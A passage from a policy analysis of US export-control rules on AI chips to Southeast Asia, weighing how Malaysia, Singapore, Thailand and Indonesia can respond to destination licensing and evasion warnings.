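Thailand and Indonesia both have reasons to act. Thailand has a blacklisted company, Megaspeed Thailand, and is trying to attract projects like the one GMI Cloud planned for Tencent. Indonesia could lose more from a long delay at a single project, since Zankore's first data center would cost up to $3.1 billion. It can also point to the police raid on Megaspeed's local subsidiary as evidence that it doesn't ignore suspected diversion.

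Anwar named only Singapore's prime minister among the ASEAN leaders he was negotiating with, so Thailand or Indonesia may also be taking part in the talks. Whether or not they are, they could benefit from an agreement if BIS offered the same terms to all five countries on its list.

### What the governments can do

The supplier has to apply for the licenses, so the governments can't do it for buyers. They can try to make BIS more willing to grant licenses, or ask it to change the rule. The table shows what Malaysia and Singapore had done on each option by December 6.

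| Option | What it could achieve | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen buyers | Give BIS fewer reasons to refuse a license | Advised operators to drop seven companies (November 24) | Investigating Megaspeed and others under local law (since February 2025) |
| Share data with BIS | Show where the chips are | Asked for a list of importers (December 1) | Working on a mechanism for US checks (November 24) |
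| Negotiate an exemption | Remove the wait for a destination license | Negotiating, with unclear aims (December 6) | Discussing "trusted access" (November 17) |
| Protest | Add political pressure | Rejected conditions against Chinese investment (December 1) | No protest reported |
| Turn to Chinese suppliers | Fill some halls without Nvidia | No new plan reported | No new plan reported |

Screening and data sharing look most useful in the short run because they address the reason BIS gave for the destination license. If a Malaysian official could tell BIS which 4,000 GPUs a cloud company had imported and confirm that all of them were still in Johor, BIS could approve the company's next application much more easily. Neither government needs a change in US law to start.

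An exemption would help more companies but would take longer. Both governments can file comments on the rule by January 19, 2027, and could use them to ask BIS to extend the exclusion for American buyers to local companies that submit the same reports and accept inspections. BIS might reasonably answer that it can investigate an American parent company much more easily than a Malaysian one.

Malaysia would gain less from protesting openly, because China has already accused the United States of economic coercion and a similar complaint could make American officials doubt Malaysia's cooperation. Chinese chips are a poor substitute for Nvidia's for now because they are scarce and legally risky.

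### The warning to countries that tolerate evasion

The governments also have to consider that BIS threatens import restrictions and harsher export treatment for countries that tolerate evasion. BIS may put foreign companies that take part in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

BIS doesn't define "tolerate" in its summary of the rule. A government that knows about a smuggling route and protects it would clearly qualify. Malaysia's case is less clear, since it requires permits and says it wants to enforce that requirement, but lacks the records to do so. Johari's public request for a list may help Malaysia, because if Washington refuses, Malaysia can argue that it tried to enforce the requirement.

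The threat of import restrictions is probably the most serious for Malaysia. Its semiconductor trade with the United States supports far more jobs than its data centers do, so it has a strong incentive to give up a few suspicious tenants to protect its factories. Singapore depends heavily on American companies and on its reputation as a safe place to trade, so a lower export-control status could hurt its economy well beyond the AI industry.

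These threats help explain Malaysia's quick response to the blacklisting. The government asked landlords to do something US law didn't require, hours after a foreign agency had listed the companies and before Malaysia's own review had found an offense. This could be seen as giving in too easily, but the concession was small, because only two of the seven companies are Malaysian and the advice didn't tell operators to drop Alibaba, ByteDance or any other large Chinese customer.

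A stronger case can be made that Malaysia acted too late. By July 2025 it was worried enough about smuggling to require export permits, but it didn't start recording who imported the chips. Johari asked Washington for that information more than 16 months later, when the rule was already in force and Nvidia had reportedly stopped the shipments. An import register wouldn't necessarily have kept Malaysia off the US list, since Singapore is on it despite having cooperated with an American inspection. But a register would have let honest companies in Johor show where their chips were, which they now need to do quickly.
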